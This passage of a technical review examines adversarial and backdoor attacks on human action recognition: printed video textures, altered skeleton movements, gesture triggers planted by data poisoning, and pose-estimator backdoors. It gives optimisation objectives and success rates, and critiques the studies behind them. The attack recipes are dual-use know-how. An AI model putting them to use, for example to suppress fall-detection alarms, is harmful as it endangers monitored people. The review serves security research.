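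The flicker that works for any scene is visible, although an observer might blame a faulty lamp. In a viewing test by Hwang and colleagues, 15 people easily noticed a flickering attack. They noticed the one-frame attack less often than they wrongly reported a difference between two identical videos. The flickering bulb also has to supply much of the scene's light, so daylight would probably weaken its effect.

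### A patch that moves with the person

Du, Wei and colleagues (2022) used a patch instead of light in *A motional but temporally consistent physical video examples*. They describe their work as the first physical attack on human action recognition, but the bulb demonstration came a year earlier, so it may only be the first to use a patch.

A digital attack can use a different pattern in every frame, but a real patch keeps the same pattern while its position in the image changes. The researchers therefore used object tracking to record the centre of the moving target in each frame, so that the patch could follow its path. They then produced a single pattern by sharing gradients across the frames. Gradients indicate how changing each pixel would affect the model's error.

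The patches had a 77.5% success rate against a system that recognised actions in real time. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper's abstract doesn't list the actions or the number of trials. If it is a simple share of trials, there must have been at least 40, since 77.5% is 31 successes out of 40. With only 40 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 88%.

### Printed textures on objects

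The models in these earlier attacks are now outdated. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. They used it for action recognition and action anticipation (predicting what someone will do next). They attached the pattern to a flat surface of an object in the scene instead of having someone wear it.

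To simulate the texture's appearance in a video, they computed each altered frame as

x̃_t = (1 − M_t)·x_t + M_t·W_t(δ).

Here x_t is the original frame and δ is the texture. W_t moves, scales and tilts the texture to fit the surface in that frame. M_t is 1 where the camera would record the texture and 0 elsewhere, such as where a hand covers it. The researchers obtained W_t by tracking points on the surface, and people checked the results.

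One texture had to work in many videos, but a change that strengthened the attack in one video often had little effect in another or weakened the attack there. The researchers therefore optimised the texture in two stages. The first made the model's internal features for different attacked clips more similar to each other than to those of the unaltered clips. The second lowered the probability of the correct label, with more weight on clips where little of the texture was visible.

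On new videos, the simulated texture changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.1% of cases for anticipation and 26.0% for recognition, averaged over three models for each task. Plain black and random textures did so in 2% to 6% of cases. Simulating the movement mattered most. Optimising the texture at a fixed position in the centre of the image reduced its success rate for anticipation to 6.6%. An ordinary expectation-over-transformation patch reached 35.7% with the same movement data, so the two-stage method added much less than the movement data did.

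Newer models were not necessarily harder to fool. For anticipation, the texture succeeded in 67.1% of cases against a small version of V-JEPA 2.1, compared with 26.1% against the larger but older V-JEPA 2. The texture also nearly tripled the prediction error of DiLA, a world model that predicts future video frames, and changed parts of the image far from the texture.

The researchers then printed the textures, attached them to real objects and filmed people using them. Against V-JEPA 2, the printed texture succeeded in 32.1% of anticipation cases and 28.2% of recognition cases. When the researchers added it digitally to the real-world recordings, the rates were 32.4% and 25.8%, so printing and filming caused little or no loss. The patterns on clothing usually lost much more of their effectiveness, perhaps because cloth wrinkles, unlike a flat surface.

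For comparison, the researchers filmed the same actions with a plain white patch in the same place, so covering part of the object cannot explain the errors. But small differences between the separate performances could have changed some labels without any attack. A printed random texture would have helped to measure this, but the paper gives results only for optimised textures.

The printed version of the simpler patch reached 28.6% and 23.1%. The paper does not give the number of clips behind these percentages. They would fit a test of 28 clips for anticipation, with 9 successes for the new method and 8 for the simpler patch, and 39 clips for recognition, with 11 successes for the new method and 9 for the simpler patch. Larger samples could give the same percentages, but the new method's advantage in the physical test may depend on very few clips.

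In simulation, strong blurring of the texture or the whole image lowered the attack's success rate, especially for anticipation, while changes in brightness, noise and JPEG compression had little effect. Xia and colleagues suggest that blur removes the fine detail the texture depends on. A fast-moving object or a poorly focused camera could have the same effect.

### Comparing the evidence

| Attack | Target model | Level of evidence | Success rate |
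|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the video stream (Li and colleagues) | C3D | Stored-data edit | Over 80% for the chosen action |
| One altered frame (Hwang and colleagues) | I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN | Stored-data edit | 97–100% |
| Uniform flicker (Pony and colleagues) | I3D | Stored-data edit | 93% synchronised, 83% unsynchronised |
| Flickering bulb (Pony and colleagues) | I3D | Controlled physical test | Examples only |
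| Moving patch (Du and colleagues) | A real-time system | Controlled physical test | 77.5%, number of trials unknown |
| Texture added by computer (Xia and colleagues) | V-JEPA 2 | Simulation | 26.1% anticipation, 34.7% recognition |
| Printed texture (Xia and colleagues) | V-JEPA 2 | Controlled physical test | 32.1% anticipation, 28.2% recognition |

The digital attacks have the highest success rates, partly because they avoid printing and filming. Most of them alter the whole image, whereas a texture covers a small part of it, and the models also differ.

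Very few physical tests exist. In May 2023, Nguyen and colleagues counted only one on action recognition, the flickering bulb, and overlooked the patch. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) still listed physical attacks on video as future research. Even digital patches had received little study on video compared with images, according to *Efficient Decision-Based Black-Box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023). The printed textures bring the total number of physical tests described here to three.

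The researchers had full access to the target model in both the bulb and printed-texture attacks. The printed-texture results are also for individual clips. Li and colleagues explain that real-time systems commonly score a series of clips, which may overlap, and smooth the scores over time. An attacker may therefore have to fool the model on many clips in a row to change the reported action.

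## Can a slight change of movement change the action that a skeleton model reports?

A printed texture cannot directly affect a skeleton-based action model, so a person who wants to mislead the model without disturbing the detector or pose estimator would have to move differently. Since 2019, researchers have computed small changes of movement that make these models mislabel actions, sometimes in nearly every case. They have worked almost entirely with stored skeleton data, so it is uncertain whether anyone could perform the altered movements.

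### Why a small change can be conspicuous

A skeleton gives an attacker much less room for changes than an image, where a change can be spread over thousands of pixels. The Kinect v2 depth camera records 25 joints, which gives 75 coordinates per frame. Moving one joint on its own also stretches or shortens the bones attached to it, whose lengths should stay fixed. Wang, He and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* that viewers easily notice jitter, even if the joints have barely moved.

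Suppose software moves a wrist by 1 cm in a single frame of a recording made at 30 frames per second. The acceleration at frame t is approximately

a_t = (x_{t+1} − 2x_t + x_{t−1}) / Δt²,

where x is the wrist's position and Δt is 1/30 of a second. Adding 1 cm to x_t alone changes the acceleration by 2 × 0.01 × 30² = 18 m/s², nearly twice the acceleration of a falling object. Now suppose the software adds the same 1 cm as a smooth swing that takes one second to complete. The shift is 0.01·sin(2πt) metres, and the added acceleration never exceeds 0.01 × (2π)², or about 0.4 m/s². The wrist moves just as far from its original path, but the first change looks like a twitch and the second would probably pass unnoticed.

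For skeletons, the attacker therefore has to limit the size of the change, as is usual for images, and also control how the change develops over time.

### Keeping the altered movement smooth

Liu, Akhtar and Mian (2019), in *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, designed an early attack of this kind, called CIASA. It requires full access to the target model, the graph network ST-GCN. The software shifts the joints in small steps towards a label that the attacker has chosen. After each step, it trims any shift that exceeds a limit. It then works outwards from the root of the skeleton and moves each joint along its bone until the bone has its original length again. The steps minimise

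L = L_pred + λ(L_smooth + L_adv).

L_pred is low when the model favours the chosen label, and L_smooth penalises acceleration. L_adv comes from a second network that learns to tell altered skeletons from real ones by the angles between their bones. The researchers set the weight λ to 10.

The chosen label was the one to which ST-GCN assigned the lowest probability. The test used NTU60, a Kinect collection with 60 action classes. ST-GCN gave the chosen label in 89.4% of cases when each coordinate could shift by at most about 1% of body height, and in 99.8% when the limit was about 3%. For someone 1.7 m tall, these limits are roughly 2 cm and 5 cm.

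One drawback of CIASA is that penalising all acceleration also flattens movements that are naturally abrupt, such as jumps. Wang and colleagues' attack, SMART, instead compares the altered movement with the original. Alongside a term for fooling the model, it minimises

L_p = 0.3·(0.6‖q − q′‖² + 0.4‖a(q) − a(q′)‖²) + 0.7·‖b(q) − b(q′)‖²,

where q and q′ are the original and altered joint positions, a gives their accelerations and b the bone lengths. An altered jump can therefore be as abrupt as the original one.

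With full access to five models, SMART caused a wrong label in 97% to 99% of cases on average, depending on the dataset. When the attack had to produce a particular label, chosen at random, it succeeded in 72% to 90% of cases on average.

Wang and colleagues then showed 41 participants original and altered movements side by side. The participants saw no difference for about 82% of the altered movements. SMART's advantage over CIASA depended on the target model. When both attacks had similar success rates against 2s-AGCN, 81% of SMART's movements passed as unaltered, compared with 49% of CIASA's. Against ST-GCN, 90% of each attack's movements passed as unaltered.

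SMART moved the joints further on average than a version of the attack that limited only how far they moved, yet participants found SMART's movements more natural. So the size of a change is a poor guide to how visible it is. The attack mostly altered joints that were already moving fast or accelerating, which suggests that the models rely heavily on those joints.

### Changing only the bones

*Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition* (2021) instead scales the length of each bone by a single factor for the whole recording, leaving the direction and timing of every movement unchanged. It rebuilds the skeleton outwards from the base of the spine, so lengthening a thigh also shifts the shin and foot. The attacker can adjust only about 30 numbers, compared with thousands when every joint can change in every frame.

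In some tests, a slight change of movement fooled the model more than 90% of the time. The model was most vulnerable to changes in the long bones near the base of the spine. Changing only the legs fooled ST-GCN in 34% to 76% of cases, depending on how much change was allowed, while changing only the head, hands or feet succeeded in less than 3%. Part of the weakness came from training. Adding randomly rotated skeletons to the training data reduced the attack's success rate against ST-GCN by about 20 percentage points at one of the limits tested.

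### Searching with only the label

CIASA, SMART and the bone-length attack all use the target model's parameters. An attacker without them could design the change on another model, but such changes don't transfer reliably between skeleton models. Movements that SMART altered to fool 2s-AGCN also fooled three other models about 98% of the time, but fooled MS-G3D only 3% of the time.

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, developed an attack called BASAR that needs only the label the model returns. To alter a movement x, the software starts from a different recording, x′, that the model already labels differently. It then makes x′ more and more like x while keeping the label wrong. Each round has up to three steps:

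1. **Random exploration.** The software tries small random steps that keep x′ at roughly the same distance from x. It draws a random step R, removes the part that points along the line to x, and computes x′ + W(R − (R·d)d). Here d is a vector of length 1 pointing from x′ to x, and W sets how far each joint may move. The researchers fixed the joints of the spine, where changes are conspicuous and do little to fool the model. If fewer than 40% of the trial steps keep the label wrong, the next steps are 10% smaller. If more than 60% do, they are 10% larger.
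2. **Aimed probing.** The software moves part of the way towards the original, to x′ + β(x − x′). If this restores the correct label, it tries again with a smaller β.
3. **Projection onto the motion manifold.** The first two steps treat the movement as a list of numbers, so they can stretch an arm or bend a knee the wrong way. The software therefore converts the skeleton to joint angles, which keeps the bone lengths fixed, and finds the closest movement whose angles stay within human limits. It also keeps the angular accelerations close to those of the original. If this correction restores the correct label, the software looks for a point between the corrected and uncorrected movements where the label is still wrong.

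The third step is slow, so the researchers ran it only once every 100 or 250 rounds. Its fallback can also leave the final movement partly outside the manifold.

BASAR succeeded in 100% of cases, but its design almost guarantees this because the search starts with a wrong label and rejects any step that would restore the correct one. The success rate is therefore less informative than how close the result comes to the original and whether a body could move that way. Cao and colleagues tested an adapted version of BASAR with limits on the size of the change and the number of queries. Its success rate on two Kinect collections ranged from 60% to 100%, depending on the model.

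### How natural are the altered movements?

Diao and colleagues counted an altered movement as natural if every pose had the right bone lengths and stayed within the joint limits. They tested BASAR on NTU60 and on HDM05, a cleaner collection of 2,337 sequences performed by five people. The table shows the share of altered movements that met this standard when any wrong label counted as a success for the attack.

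| Target model | HDM05 | NTU60 |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.55% | 4.68% |
| FR-Head | 93.2% | 10.8% |
| SGN | 60.52% | 28.95% |
| CTR-GCN | 45.0% | 2.2% |
| MS-G3D | 0.13% | 0.86% |

The researchers concluded that natural movements that can fool a model are "rather common". This is true for some models on HDM05, but such movements were uncommon on NTU60. When the attack had to produce one particular label, its highest success rate on NTU60 was 2.63%.

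The test is strict because a single bad pose disqualifies the whole movement, and some failures may be slight. For MS-G3D on HDM05, the bone lengths were wrong by only 1.78% on average. Tracking errors also make bone lengths vary in the original NTU60 recordings, which may make the projection less effective. But the test examines poses one at a time, so a movement could pass even if it would make a person fall over.

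Diao and colleagues also asked 50 people to compare original and altered movements side by side, using only HDM05. Participants saw no difference in 89.9% of cases. They saw none in 94.6% of cases where the altered movement had passed the naturalness test and 84.7% where it had failed, so people often didn't notice an unnatural pose.

When participants had to choose between the original label and the model's wrong one, they picked the original 79.6% of the time. For movements altered to fool SGN, they picked it only 67.5% of the time. Fooling SGN requires larger changes, and some of them may have altered the action itself. In those cases, the model's new label would not clearly be an error.

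### Fewer queries, or none

BASAR averaged 3,636 queries per movement against ST-GCN on HDM05 and 14,640 against MS-G3D on NTU60. The ISAAC-K attack by Cao and colleagues needs far fewer. It uses a local copy of ST-GCN to find the joints that contribute most to the label, and changes only 18 of the 25 joints in a 3D skeleton, or 12 of 17 in a 2D one.

ISAAC-K also simplifies the search by shifting all the selected coordinates by the same amount, so it only has to find the direction of each shift. It reverses the direction for large blocks of coordinates, then for smaller ones, and keeps a reversal if it allows a smaller shift to fool the model. Bone lengths may change by up to 10%.

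ISAAC-K caused a wrong label in 83% to 100% of cases against eight models on NTU60 and the larger NTU120. Successful attacks took 17 to 75 queries on average. Producing a particular label was much harder and succeeded in 19% to 31% of cases on two-dimensional skeletons.

It is less clear whether people would notice these changes. Researchers asked 80 participants which label best described each movement. The paper reports that 92.5% of participants "could not choose the original label" for altered movements, and concludes that the attack preserved the meaning of the action. The reported result, if correct, supports the opposite conclusion. The paper's wording may be a mistake, but the result can't be used as written.

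In another part of the study, participants were asked to tell the altered version of a movement from the original. They were right only 32% of the time, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The paper presents this as evidence that the changes were hard to detect, but a rate that low suggests that participants did perceive a difference and tended to mistake the altered movement for the original.

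*Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs no queries to the target model. The attacker has only unlabelled skeleton recordings, and no access to the model or its training data. The attack software trains its own network to place similar movements close together, then alters a movement so that the network places it near dissimilar ones. If those dissimilar movements belong to other action classes, the target model may assign the altered movement to a different class.

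The method also accounts for how each frame depends on earlier ones. An ordinary attack calculates the effect of changing each frame separately. Lu and colleagues add the effect that a change in one frame would have on the next, estimated from the recording. This helps keep the altered movement close to the motion manifold. Cao and colleagues describe the method's success rate as low.

### Using a model of natural movement

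*Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic movements by removing the noise in many steps. The attack software adds noise to the original movement and to the version it is altering. It then calculates one noise-removal step for each, using the correct label for the original and a randomly chosen wrong label for the altered version. It uses the difference between the two results to adjust the altered version, and repeats the process until the target model's label changes. The attack does not use the target model's parameters.

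The researchers compared their attack with SMART and with I-FGSM, a standard attack that repeatedly follows the target model's gradient. All the target models added random noise to their inputs as a defence. The researchers measured naturalness by the fourth derivative of joint position, which is high when acceleration changes abruptly, so lower scores mean smoother movement.

| Data collection | Measure | I-FGSM | SMART | Chang and colleagues |
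|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100STYLE | Success rate | 79.2% | 34.2% | 100% |
| 100STYLE | Naturalness score | 169.3 | 111.3 | 16.4 |
| HDM05 | Success rate | 90.2% | 72.9% | 99.8% |
| HDM05 | Naturalness score | 1,284.6 | 991.5 | 184.5 |
| NTU60 | Success rate | 95.1% | 67.6% | 100% |
| NTU60 | Naturalness score | 399.0 | 403.9 | 395.8 |

On the two cleaner collections, 100STYLE and HDM05, the new attack produced much smoother movements. On NTU60, its movements were barely smoother, SMART kept bone lengths steadier, and I-FGSM's movements matched the statistics of the original data more closely. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the NTU60 recordings, which hides the noise an attack adds. NTU60's Kinect recordings are probably closer than studio motion capture to what a surveillance or home system would record.

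In a further test on 100STYLE, the software checked the target model's label only after finishing the attack, so the attack got no feedback from the model. It still succeeded in 97.5% of cases on average, compared with 42% to 65% for attacks transferred from other models.

This depends, however, on the altered movement still belonging to its original class. The diffusion model steers the movement towards a different label, so it could in principle become a real example of that label. In the user study, participants looked for altered movements in batches that all had the same original label. They detected this attack less often than the others, which is some evidence that the movements kept their class, because a movement of another class should have stood out. But the paper does not state how many people took part, and the participants did not name the actions.

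### Could a person perform these movements?

Diao and colleagues call natural altered movements "implementable", but later say only that people could perform them in theory. Chang and colleagues write that people can physically perform the movements their attack produces, but their evidence is the smoothness score, which doesn't measure balance or how accurately a person would have to move. None of the studies discussed here had a person perform an optimised movement.

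The closest test to a physical attack is by Liu and colleagues. They altered 240 NTU60 movements with CIASA and used computer graphics to produce realistic videos of people making them. A pose estimator then recovered the skeletons from the videos and passed them to ST-GCN. After this conversion, the model's accuracy was 53.3% for the original movements and 38.9% for the altered ones, so the attack still had some effect. The conversion itself reduced accuracy more than the attack did, since ST-GCN normally reached 88.3% on NTU60. In the paper's example, the model gave a wrong label, but not the one the attacker had chosen.

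This was a simulation in which the virtual people followed the altered skeletons exactly. It also used a version of CIASA that allows large changes to the legs. In one example, the limits on how far joints could shift increased from the hips to the feet, which could move by more than half of body height. The model's label changed from "cheer up" to "kicking". If the legs moved nearly that far, a human observer might have agreed with the new label.

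The bone-length paper argues that performing the other attacks is "almost infeasible", because a person would need perfect coordination throughout the movement. They would have to control dozens of joints to within a few centimetres, with the right timing, while carrying out the original action. The sensor also adds errors. Diao and colleagues left NTU60 out of their perceptual tests because the recordings were so noisy that participants struggled to tell whether a movement had been attacked. That noise could easily mask a deliberate change of similar size. BASAR's movements would be especially easy to disrupt, because the search stops just beyond the point where the label changes.

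Many of the altered skeletons also have bones of the wrong length, which no one can achieve by moving differently. The bone-length paper suggests that a person could change the apparent lengths with clothing or a false extension to an arm. This would require much less coordination, since each length stays constant throughout the movement. But the attack worked best on the legs, and the researchers did not test whether clothing or an extension would make a pose estimator output the lengths the attack needs.

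An attacker could also use expectation over transformation to optimise a movement so that it works even when performed inaccurately. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this would make the movement less natural. When they optimised SMART for its average effect under the random noise added by one target model, its success rate rose from 43% to 81%, but its naturalness score worsened from 98 to 341 and the skeleton's bone lengths varied about eight times as much. Noise from a sensor or an imprecise performer would differ from this artificial noise, but the attacker would probably face a similar trade-off.

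No one has tested Cao and colleagues' larger changes, which replaced the legs of recorded skeletons, on real people either. People have performed the movements that trigger backdoor attacks, but in those cases the attacker had already trained the model to respond to them.

For now, these methods are more plausible for an attacker who can alter the skeleton data directly. Cao and colleagues designed ISAAC-K for an attacker who intercepts skeletons on their way to a cloud server and can easily make exact changes to joint positions. But such an attacker could also replace a fall with an old recording of someone sitting quietly. A slight change is better than this substitution mainly when a person or another system compares the skeleton with what actually happened.

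## Can an ordinary gesture be planted as a hidden trigger?

The optimised movements that fool skeleton models are hard to perform accurately. A backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker alters part of the training data so that the model learns to respond to a chosen movement, such as a nod. The altered data can include many slightly different versions of the movement, so a rough performance may be enough.

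Suppose D is the untouched part of the training data and P the part that the attacker selects. T adds the trigger to a sequence, and y* is the label that the attacker wants. The developer then unknowingly trains the model f to

minimise Σ_{(x,y)∈D} L(f(x), y) + Σ_{x∈P} L(f(T(x)), y*).

The first sum keeps the model accurate on ordinary movements, and the second links the trigger to the attacker's label. If the altered sequences come from many actions, the trigger is the main thing they have in common, so relying on it is the easiest way for the model to reduce its error on them.

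### Adding a gesture to a recording

In *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024), Zheng, Yu and colleagues present the Physical Skeleton Backdoor Attack, which uses three gestures as triggers: nodding, bending sideways and crossing the hands in front of the body.

Their software blends the gesture into an existing recording by changing the angles between bones. If a joint is at position p and the vector b leads from it to the next joint, a rotation by the angle θ moves the next joint to

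p + R(θ)b,

where R(θ) is the rotation. The bone keeps its length, and every joint further along the chain moves with it. A rotation low in the spine therefore tilts the whole upper body, while the arm can continue to salute.

The software also varies when the gesture occurs and how far it goes. Backdoors with a fixed trigger tend to fail in the physical world. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that their attacks on image classifiers became much less effective when the trigger's appearance or position differed from the training images. No two nods are identical, so a model trained on a single version might not respond to another.

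### Real people in front of a Kinect

In tests on stored data, the attack succeeded more often as the share of altered sequences rose, while accuracy on unaltered sequences stayed about the same. Zheng and colleagues then made 3,400 recordings with a Kinect V2 camera in five indoor and outdoor settings. Participants performed the gestures, some slight and others exaggerated, and the researchers tested these in combination with 17 common actions, such as sitting down, jumping up and kicking.

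When 2% of the training data was altered, bending sideways produced the attacker's label in about 86% to 95% of cases across tests, while nodding did so in only about 50% to 80%. Zheng and colleagues summarise the physical success rate as over 85%, but only 14 of their 27 results with 2% of the data altered exceed that figure, and none of the 14 involves nodding.

Nodding probably works less well than bending sideways, which shifts the whole upper body, because it moves little besides the head and the sensor's errors can hide such a small movement. Nodding was the most discreet gesture but the least reliable, although an attacker who can nod again after a failed attempt may not need a high success rate.

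This is much stronger than the physical evidence for optimised movements, but the researchers do not state how many people took part. They also used a Kinect, the type of sensor used to record common training datasets such as NTU60. An ordinary camera with a pose estimator would make different errors, which could weaken the trigger.

### Leaving the labels correct

The attacker can plant the trigger in two ways. In the first, changed-label poisoning, they add the gesture to sequences of other actions and relabel them, so a kick with a sideways bend might carry the label "salute". These labels visibly don't match the actions, and *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes them as easy for human inspectors to detect.

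In unchanged-label poisoning, the attacker adds the gesture only to sequences that already have the desired label. For example, a person salutes while bending sideways, and the label "salute" is still correct. This makes the trigger harder to plant, probably because the model can already recognise the salute from the arm, so learning the bend would barely improve its accuracy. Even with a method for strengthening the trigger, Zheng and colleagues had to alter 30% to 90% of the sequences in the target class, and the success rate stayed below 80%.

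Those percentages refer to a single class, so they can't be compared directly with the 2% for changed labels. In a collection with 60 equally large classes, 30% to 90% of one class is 0.5% to 1.5% of all the data. Keeping the change unnoticed is the harder part, since at least 30% of the people saluting would also be bending sideways.

Changed labels can also leave a statistical trace. In the same collection, 2% of the data is more sequences than one class contains. If the attacker relabelled that many sequences from other classes as "salute", the "salute" class would more than double.

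### Changing a predicted movement

Some models predict how a person will move next, for example so that a robot can avoid them. In *BadHMP*, Xu, Wang and Chang (2024) planted a backdoor in two such models, using a movement of the left arm as the trigger. The models take 50 frames of a skeleton sequence and predict the next 25, which cover one second.

To add the trigger, the researchers copied the arm movement from another recording. For each joint j of the arm, they calculated the new position as

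x̃_j = x_s + (z_j − z_s).

Here x_s is the position of the shoulder in the original recording, and z_j and z_s are the positions of joint j and the shoulder in the other recording, after scaling its bones to the right lengths. The researchers left the rest of the body unchanged. They then replaced the following second with a whole-body movement that the attacker had chosen.

The table shows the average distance between predicted and reference joint positions one second ahead. For ordinary input, the reference is the person's actual movement. For input with the trigger, it is the movement the attacker wanted the model to predict.

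| Share of training data altered | Human3.6M, ordinary input | Human3.6M, with trigger | CMU-Mocap, ordinary input | CMU-Mocap, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 118.3 mm | 168.5 mm | 89.1 mm | 239.5 mm |
| 2% | 115.4 mm | 13.8 mm | 88.1 mm | 46.2 mm |
| 5% | 120.5 mm | 9.2 mm | 88.6 mm | 16.7 mm |
| 10% | 121.1 mm | 7.1 mm | 87.3 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 15% | 118.3 mm | 5.8 mm | 89.9 mm | 6.9 mm |

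The two motion-capture collections were tested with different models, so the columns do not show which collection is easier to poison. In both, poisoning 2% was enough to bring the prediction much closer to the attacker's movement, with almost no effect on ordinary predictions.

The attack is more precise than ordinary prediction partly because always producing the same movement is easier than predicting the many ways people can move. The training and test data also contained the same copied arm movement, so the experiment does not show whether the model would respond to somebody imitating it imperfectly. Nobody performed the movement in front of a sensor.

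### Making a body vanish from the pose estimate

An attacker can also plant a backdoor one stage earlier, in the pose estimator. In *Invisibility Cloak*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) used a red square covering about 0.4% of the image as the trigger. They pasted it into the middle of 100 training images, 0.08% of the COCO collection, and replaced the correct joint positions with labels that did not represent a person.

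The researchers tried three kinds of false label:

- All keypoints lie at a single point, so the "body" has no size.
- Every heatmap is empty. The software still has to choose a highest value, so it places all the keypoints in a corner of the image.
- The keypoints form the odd pattern that an ordinary estimator outputs for a landscape with nobody in it. The researchers averaged its predictions for several such pictures.

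The landscape pattern usually worked best. It also looks more like normal output than the other two, which makes it harder to detect.

The "attack success rate" that Zhang and colleagues report measures how closely the estimated keypoints match the false ones, using the same scores that normally measure accuracy. It is not the share of people who vanished. They also conclude that more accurate pose estimators are less vulnerable, but their evidence for this is weak. They compared estimators by dividing each attack score by the estimator's ordinary accuracy, which gives a more accurate estimator a lower result even if the attack score is the same.

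Whether the person vanishes depends on the rest of the system. In a top-down pipeline, the person detector can still draw a box around them, and software could raise an alarm if the box contains no plausible skeleton. The researchers suggest adding a detector as a defence, but note that an attacker might plant a backdoor in that too.

All of these tests used images edited to include the red square, rather than photographs of a real one. The researchers tried several sizes and positions, but for each model they used the same size and position in training and testing. Given what Li, Zhai and colleagues found about fixed triggers, a printed square might work much less well unless the attacker varied the square during training.

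### Can the developer remove the backdoor?

Zheng and colleagues tested three existing defences against their skeleton attack, and none reliably stopped it. These tests were digital and used only one trigger, bending sideways, which had the strongest results in physical tests. A weaker trigger such as nodding might be easier to remove.

In the motion-prediction study, the defender continued training the model on 30% of the original, unaltered data. On Human3.6M, the distance between the model's prediction and the attacker's movement rose from 7.1 to 21.7 mm, still far below the error of 122.7 mm on ordinary input. The model largely kept its response to the trigger, perhaps because nothing in the extra training contradicted it.

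Some defences worked better on the pose estimators. One removes the parts of the network that stay inactive on clean images, since they may serve only the backdoor. This weakened the attack considerably and preserved ordinary accuracy. Another retrains a copy of the model on clean images, then uses the copy to correct the original. This also had a strong effect but did not eliminate the backdoor.

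Filtering the altered images out of the training data helped only slightly, because the few that remained were enough to plant the trigger. Cleaning each new image before pose estimation weakened the attack but also made the model less accurate on ordinary poses. The more successful defences need images that the developer knows are unaltered, which may be hard to obtain if the attacker has tampered with the main source of data.

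### Triggers for robots and video models

Since 2025, researchers have extended physical backdoors to robots, but the triggers are usually objects or the robot's own state. No one appears to have published a test in which a person's gesture, recorded by a camera, sets off a backdoor in a robot or a current video model.

The physical tests on robots nevertheless show that such triggers can be ordinary. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) used common workplace objects to make real robot arms drop an item while lifting it. In the best case, the attack succeeded in all 10 runs. *State Backdoor* (2026) made a robot arm fail at tasks such as placing a block in a cup by slightly changing its starting posture. *StepTrigger* (2026) used the contact between a legged robot's feet and the ground as the trigger.

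Two attacks on models that generate or predict video come closer to involving movement. In *BadAction* (2026), the trigger is a short sequence of control inputs from the user, after which the generated video freezes. The model receives these inputs directly, so the attack does not depend on recognising a body. *BadDreamer* (2026) uses a delivery rider in yellow as the trigger for a model that predicts traffic scenes. Its altered training clips show the rider in the first frames but not the later ones, so the model learns to predict a clear road. A second model then uses that prediction to plan the car's path. The trigger is the rider's appearance, so any rider who looks similar might set it off.

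### Setting off the trigger by accident

An ordinary gesture makes a convenient trigger because nobody finds it suspicious, but people may also make it by chance. Dao and colleagues, who planted physical triggers in models that recognise faces and animals, name accidental activation as a limitation. If a nod makes a system report "salute", its owner may soon notice the error.

The consequences could be worse in fall detection. Many people bend sideways as they fall. If an attacker planted that movement as the trigger for "sitting", the backdoor could suppress alarms for people who know nothing about it. The published tests do not measure this risk.

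An attacker can make accidental triggering less likely by requiring two signals at once. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a robot backdoor that needs both a particular starting posture and a faint pattern in the camera image. In the altered training episodes, 58% of frames contain both signals and train the robot to fail. The rest pair the correct action with only the posture or a weaker form of the pattern, so the robot learns to ignore either signal alone. An attacker could try the same with two gestures, though a person would then have to perform both correctly.

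### Who could alter the training data?

Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies the training data and knows nothing about the model or how the developer will train it. The attacker could also train a model on the altered data and distribute the model instead. Zhang and colleagues also consider two other possible attackers: intruders who break into stored data, and cloud providers with access to their customers' files. Any of these attackers could change both the recordings and the labels.

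Zhang and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could post altered images online and wait for developers to collect them. This would be harder with their method because it depends on false joint positions. If the developer collects only the images and has someone else mark the joints, that person will probably mark their real positions and the attack will fail. The attack would work only if the developer also accepted the attacker's joint positions.

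Unchanged-label poisoning does not have this weakness. In principle, a person filmed for the training data could plant the trigger by making an extra gesture every time they perform a particular action. In a large dataset with many participants, one person could hardly affect 30% of a class. The attack would be more feasible in a small dataset recorded at a single site, but nobody seems to have tested this.

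## Are gesture systems that use radio or muscle signals open to the same attacks?

Some gesture systems use Wi-Fi, radar or electrodes on the skin instead of a camera. An ordinary printed pattern has no effect on them, but attackers can mislead their models in other ways. A user might, for example, copy another person's gesture or wear a metal reflector. In most published attacks, a third party instead adds a radio signal while somebody else is using the system or while the room is empty.

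### From a moving hand to a label

A Wi-Fi receiver constantly measures how the signal has changed on its way from the transmitter, because it needs this information to decode the data. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WiAdv*, write the measurement as

H(f, t) = Σ_l α_l·e^{−j2πfτ_l},

where f is the radio frequency and t the time. The signal arrives by many paths, some direct and some reflected. For each path l, α_l describes how much the signal weakens and τ_l is the delay. The exponential gives the phase, which is the wave's position in its cycle.

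When a hand moves, the path of the radio signal reflecting off it changes length, which changes the signal's phase. If the path length changes at speed v, the reflected signal has a Doppler shift of f_D = f·v/c, where f is the signal's original frequency and c is the speed of light. At 5.7 GHz, a change of 1 metre per second gives a shift of 19 Hz. Clapping and drawing a circle produce different sequences of shifts, which a neural network learns to tell apart.

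Radar sends out signals designed to measure distance, speed and angle. *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that turns each hand gesture into a series of 32 maps of where the reflections came from, which a neural network then classifies. A muscle-sensing armband measures the electrical activity of the forearm. The Myo, for example, does this with eight electrodes, 200 times a second.

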